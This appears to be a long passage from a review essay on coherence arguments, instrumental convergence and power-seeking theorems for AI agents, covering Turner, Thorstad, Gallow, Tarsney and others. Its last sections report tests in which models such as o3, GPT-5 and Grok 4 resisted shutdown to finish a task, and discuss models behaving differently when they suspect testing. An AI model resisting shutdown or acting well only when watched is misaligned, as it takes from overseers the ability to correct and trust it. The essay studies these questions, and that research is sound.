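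Philosophers also disagree about how an agent with incomplete preferences should gamble. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two envelopes contains the law offer and which the place in music, and someone adds a dollar to the left envelope. The left envelope now gives the same chances of slightly better prizes. Yet however the coin lands, the agent would have no preference between the two prizes if it saw them. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the agent must prefer the left envelope, against the view that either choice is permissible. Lederman, in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, presents a related puzzle and asks whether it shows that rational preferences have to be complete. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, favor revising decision theory, since incomplete preferences are so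 common in ordinary life.

### What is left of the argument

The strict argument fails, but Grace and Bales each defend a weaker claim. Grace thinks there is a real pressure towards coherence. An AI or its developers might correct its inconsistencies, or more coherent systems might outcompete others. She guesses that this also makes systems more goal-directed. An agent that values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start preferring some elaborate sequence of trades. But she says nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still violate the axioms in well-known experiments. The research group AI Impacts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, adds that there may be no such pressure on systems without preferences of the relevant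 kind.

Bales expects AI to move towards approximate expected-utility maximization, mostly in situations that it meets often or that carry a serious risk of exploitation. He recommends using expected-utility theory alongside game theory, models from cognitive science and informal ideas about goals, which amounts to Weisberg's multiple-models idealization. Determining whether approximate maximizers meet Laymon's condition requires evidence from real systems.

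### Measuring preferences in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, usually ten times per prompt, and also swapped the order of the options. They then fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

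P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 2 and 1, each with a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose the one with the higher average about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, whereas coin tosses would produce cycles in a quarter of them. The value larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to its expected utility. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. When the researchers varied the language, phrasing or option labels, the rankings of the two models they checked, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, changed little.

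This is good evidence of transitivity but much weaker evidence about completeness. The models had to answer A or B, and some always gave the same letter when they had no clear preference. Mazeika and colleagues counted this as indifference, which improved the fit, but a preferential gap could produce the same answers. To distinguish a gap from indifference, one would have to improve an option slightly and see whether the choice changed, as with the law firm's hundred dollars.

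Other experiments suggest that the measurements depend on the question. The replication study *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) revisited an apparent difference between GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning models on the trolley dilemma, in which pulling a lever kills one person to save several. With a reworded prompt, all four models in the study gave almost entirely utilitarian answers. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models to put numbers on people's preferences. If someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a mug, they should pay $10 to exchange the mug for the lamp. The models' judgments departed from this pattern so much that no single utility function could faithfully summarize them. The models were estimating a user's preferences, not their own, but the results show that a model can be unreliable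 about *how much* better one thing is than another. Expected utility, unlike a ranking, requires this information.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) is the most direct challenge to *Utility Engineering*. Zhou and Ackerman repeated the preference test on seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won. Other language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Entries written for an outcome the model had ranked highly won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. A direct instruction to try hard raised the win rate to 76.8%.

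The models may not have treated the sponsor as real. But entries written for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor, so the stated consequences affected the work in some cases. Zhou and Ackerman measured only the quality of writing, and a preference that does not improve an AI's essays might still affect which action it takes as an agent. Even so, a consistent ranking on a questionnaire is not enough to show that a system works towards what it ranks highly, as an expected-utility maximizer would.

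### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the mistakes of AI models look like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal or like random failure. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. If the right answer is 10 and a model's answers average 12 with a variance of 1, the error (bias squared plus variance) is 5 and error-incoherence is 20%. If a better model's answers average 10.5 with the same variance, the error is only 1.25 but error-incoherence is 80%. A model can therefore improve while a larger share of its remaining error is random.

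The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder tasks take longer, but that does not fully explain the rise, because error-incoherence was also higher in the longer attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less random on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. In small models trained to imitate an optimizer descending towards a minimum, bias fell faster than variance as size increased.

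Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The result counts against assuming that an AI will act as a steady maximizer on long tasks. But an agent with a stable goal can still make random errors, as when a chess player who always wants to win blunders in a different way each game. Developers can also reduce variance. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced it in inverse proportion to the number of answers, although an agent that has already acted in the world often cannot go back and try again.

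The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training objectives matched the tasks reasonably well. They worry that the opposite will happen when developers train a model on the wrong objective. As models became more capable, their other errors would shrink, leaving mostly the systematic error caused by the objective.

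## Whether agents with different goals would all seek power

Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected very different goals to lead to the same intermediate aims, so they doubted that an AI that steadily pursued a harmless goal would itself be harmless. An agent whose goal is to calculate digits of π and one whose goal is to make paperclips would both do better by staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged, improving their abilities and acquiring resources. Bostrom called this *instrumental convergence*. Formal versions of the argument usually assume that the agent maximizes expected utility, which the coherence argument was meant to establish.

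### Three claims in one thesis

In 2012 Bostrom wrote that certain means would help "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- *Goal realization*: certain means would make agents with many different goals more likely to succeed.
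- *Goal pursuit*: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

An argument that AI will cause a catastrophe needs the last claim, which the other two do not imply. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, adds that being a billionaire might help him too, but he is unlikely to pursue it because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Some people reply that a superintelligent agent would give up little by making such efforts. Gallow answers that what counts as giving something up depends on what the agent wants, so the reply already assumes something about its desires.

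In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions an earlier step in Bostrom's argument. The argument needs an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal. Sharadin argues that neither of the two leading accounts supports the conclusion that nearly every goal gives an agent reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources.

Defenders of the catastrophic claim often point to badly specified goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, which rejected it because the aim of curing cancer was to prevent suffering. He concludes that language models are much less likely than simpler systems to take an instruction so literally. But a good answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a model would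 act. Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition suggested the same about stated preferences.

### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to replace such examples with a proof. They model the world as a *Markov decision process*, which has a finite list of states and fixed probabilities that each action will lead from one state to another. The agent receives a reward R(s) whenever it is in state s. A *policy* specifies what it does in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest possible expected value of

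R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, and a patient agent has a γ close to 1. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the highest expected total reward the agent can obtain starting from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being there, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can either stay or move to one other state and remain there, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

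Turner and colleagues permute the rewards to find out what an agent would prefer under most goals. Suppose a very patient agent can end up in shutdown or in any of five other states, and will stay wherever it ends up. The rewards 1 to 6 can be assigned to the six states, one to each, in 720 ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in 120 of them, so the agent prefers shutdown one time in six. The probability is the same if the rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

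The general proof pairs each goal that makes shutdown the best state with one that does not, by swapping shutdown's reward with that of another lasting state. At least half of the permutations of any reward function therefore favour avoiding shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a sequel by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, raised this share to three-quarters for a small example with several alternatives to shutdown. It also suggested that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

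Under the theorem's idealizations, the agent follows an optimal policy in a finite world that it fully knows, and every permutation of its rewards counts equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal, that agents often cannot observe everything relevant and that developers try to choose good rewards. They also say they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

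An appendix to the paper describes an agent that falls short of optimality. It can go left, where it can reach two final states, or right, where it can reach three. But two of the three states on the right each require one specific action out of 10^(10^10). An optimal agent has more power on the right, but an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find those two actions, so it has more usable power on the left. Relaxing the assumption of optimality therefore reverses which direction gives the agent more power in this example.

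### The Dreamland objection

Thorstad objects to the counting of goals. He imagines replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a region the agent can never leave but where it can move freely between states, doing something harmless in each, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

We can see this in the example by replacing shutdown with 15 Dreamland states in which the agent can stay. There are now 20 lasting states, and for three-quarters of goals the best one is in Dreamland. If we could predict what an AI would do by counting goals, we could apparently make it safe by adding enough Dreamland states.

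A natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would value all these states about equally. If the 15 states always have the same reward, they count as one, and the agent prefers Dreamland only one time in six. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but points out that it abandons the method of counting. The other five states might also share a single reward, in which case the agent prefers Dreamland half the time. The result therefore depends on which differences the agent cares about, although the argument was supposed to hold whatever its goals are. A running AI can plausibly bring about more outcomes that differ in ways it cares about than one that has shut down, but this is a claim about its goals and needs support.

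Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering people. In the theorem, power means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek that too. He also doesn't think that permuting someone's values reveals much about them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have ended up with those values, and listing more crimes he might have committed would not make that any more likely. This is a good objection when training reliably teaches an AI which outcomes are bad, but it is less reassuring to people who expect training to fail at that.

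### What random desires would lead to

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that we should treat a superintelligent agent's desires as random. He assumes that the agent's desire for each possible outcome has the same average strength, is equally likely to be above or below that average by any given amount, and is independent of the agent's other desires. In a one-off choice between two options with different expected consequences, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. If someone offers it a single chance to acquire resources, it is as likely to refuse as to accept.

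With three or more options, a bias appears towards those that leave less to chance. Suppose also that the strengths of the desires follow a normal distribution. The spread of an option's possible expected utilities is then proportional to

√(Σ P(w)²)

where P(w) is the probability of outcome w if the agent chooses that option. This is 1 for a sure thing, about 0.71 for a coin toss between two outcomes and 0.5 for an even draw among four. An average over several random desires tends to be middling, while a single desire is more often very strong or very weak. If all seven outcomes are different, the agent takes the sure thing about 38% of the time, the coin toss 33% and the draw 29%. The sure thing is also the most likely to be the worst option.

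Gallow finds two other biases, one towards keeping one's present desires and one towards having more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources as such. Self-improvement may even leave more to chance, because the agent doesn't know what it will choose once it is smarter. He concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's expectation of a catastrophe.

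### When power predicts behaviour

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, though he doubts that the threat of exploitation would make it do so. He treats the agent's utilities as random, with every outcome equally likely to have a high utility. Unlike in Gallow's model, the utilities of different outcomes need not be independent.

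Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one situation offers everything that another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it, because the agent cannot do worse there and may do better. If the wider range extends the narrower one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and would even give something up for it. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and the agent can give whichever it likes best a probability of 50%, leaving 25% for each of the others. With more computing power, it could raise that 50% to 80%. It would then do better whatever it wanted, unless it was indifferent among all three. Tarsney also compares ranges after relabelling the outcomes, which covers more situations but never makes the choice certain.

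Tarsney's definition of power explains why survival might be useful for most goals. An agent that survives can still do nothing, and Tarsney assumes, "with a modicum of idealization", that doing nothing leads to the same outcomes as being destroyed. Survival then gives the agent at least as much power as destruction would. In Gallow's model, surviving idly and being destroyed can count as different outcomes, because the agent might care about the difference. In that case, neither the range of outcomes possible if the agent survives nor the range possible if it is destroyed contains the other.

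Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, and we often can't rank the options by power. Suppose there are four outcomes, and an agent values a good outcome at 1 and a bad one at 0. In one situation, the agent can eliminate any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent content with any outcome but one has an expected utility of 1 in the first situation and 5/6 in the second. An agent content with only one outcome gets 1/3 and 1/2, so it prefers the second. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

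The prediction is stronger when an agent has a good chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximizer can do better. Tarsney also shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, so the conclusion does not depend on reaching an impossible ideal. This is the kind of guarantee Laymon wanted, but it applies to how much power the agent could get, not to how closely the agent resembles a maximizer. If AI systems face many strong competitors, seeking power will often be risky and use up resources, and we can infer little from the thesis about what they will do. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals. He also notes that an agent can gain power without taking it from others. For example, if everyone in a group would accept anyone's choice of pizza, each member has absolute power over the order.

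### Trained agents and Turner's second thoughts

Turner and Tadepalli's sequel does not require policies to be optimal. It applies to agents whose choices change in the right way when someone changes their goal, including some that compare only a few plans or settle for one that is good enough. But the proof still relies on counting permutations, so Dreamland remains a problem.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, use this result to study the effect of training, considering only the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behaviour was compatible with the goal of getting the coin and with the goal of reaching the end. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent ignored it and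 went to the end.

Training does not determine the rewards of states the agent never visited, so Krakovna and Kramar can permute those rewards without changing how the agent behaved in training. Suppose the agent enters an unfamiliar situation where it can either shut down or reach any of n states it can revisit indefinitely. In their model, shutdown gives its reward only once, and a patient enough agent cares more about repeated rewards. For each goal that favours shutdown, swapping rewards produces n different goals that favour staying on. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with its training therefore favour staying on, which is five-sixths if n is 5.

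The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal at all, that training selects this goal at random from those compatible with it, that rewards are never negative and that the agent cannot return to any state from its training. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, the proof still relies on an idealization, but one about which goals are compatible with training rather than about optimality. The CoinRun agent gives some reason to doubt that the selection is random, because when the coin moved, the agent kept doing something simple that had worked before rather than pursuing an arbitrary goal. An AI's behavior in a new situation may depend much more on which goals are easy to learn than on how many are mathematically possible.

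Turner has since changed his mind about his first theorem. Another researcher had told him online that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. Turner replied with what was in effect a defence of Galilean idealization, comparing his theorem to a model of a spherical cow, which one can make more realistic by adding the differences that matter. His critic answered that an optimal policy is more like a cheat sheet than a simplified version of skill, and that one for the real world would need infinite computing power. Turner later wrote that the critic had been right and that ignoring him had made his own work much less useful. He has also argued that AI systems do not generally try to maximize the reward that developers use to train them. He still finds the theorems interesting, but as results about goals that an agent represents internally and uses to plan.

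### Tests on AI models

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines what he considers the most comprehensive study of whether AI models resist shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that moving on to the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers gave that instruction priority over all others, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining to them how to shut down or why they should.

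These results support the claim that some AI systems will pursue a means to their goals, since the models had a task to finish and shutdown would interrupt it. But clearer instructions also affected the models' behaviour, so the task was not the only influence on it. Thorstad notes that this was a single task in which nobody could come to harm. We can therefore infer little from it about whether an AI would resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe.

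Tests like this are also harder to interpret if a model suspects that it is being tested. A low rate of bad behaviour could then mean that the model always behaves well, or only that it does so when it expects someone to be watching. Researchers could also overestimate bad behaviour if a model takes a scenario for fiction and does something it would not do if the consequences were real. Running more scenarios of the same kind doesn't solve this, because the suspicion may affect all of them. Researchers can compare the cases in which a model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.
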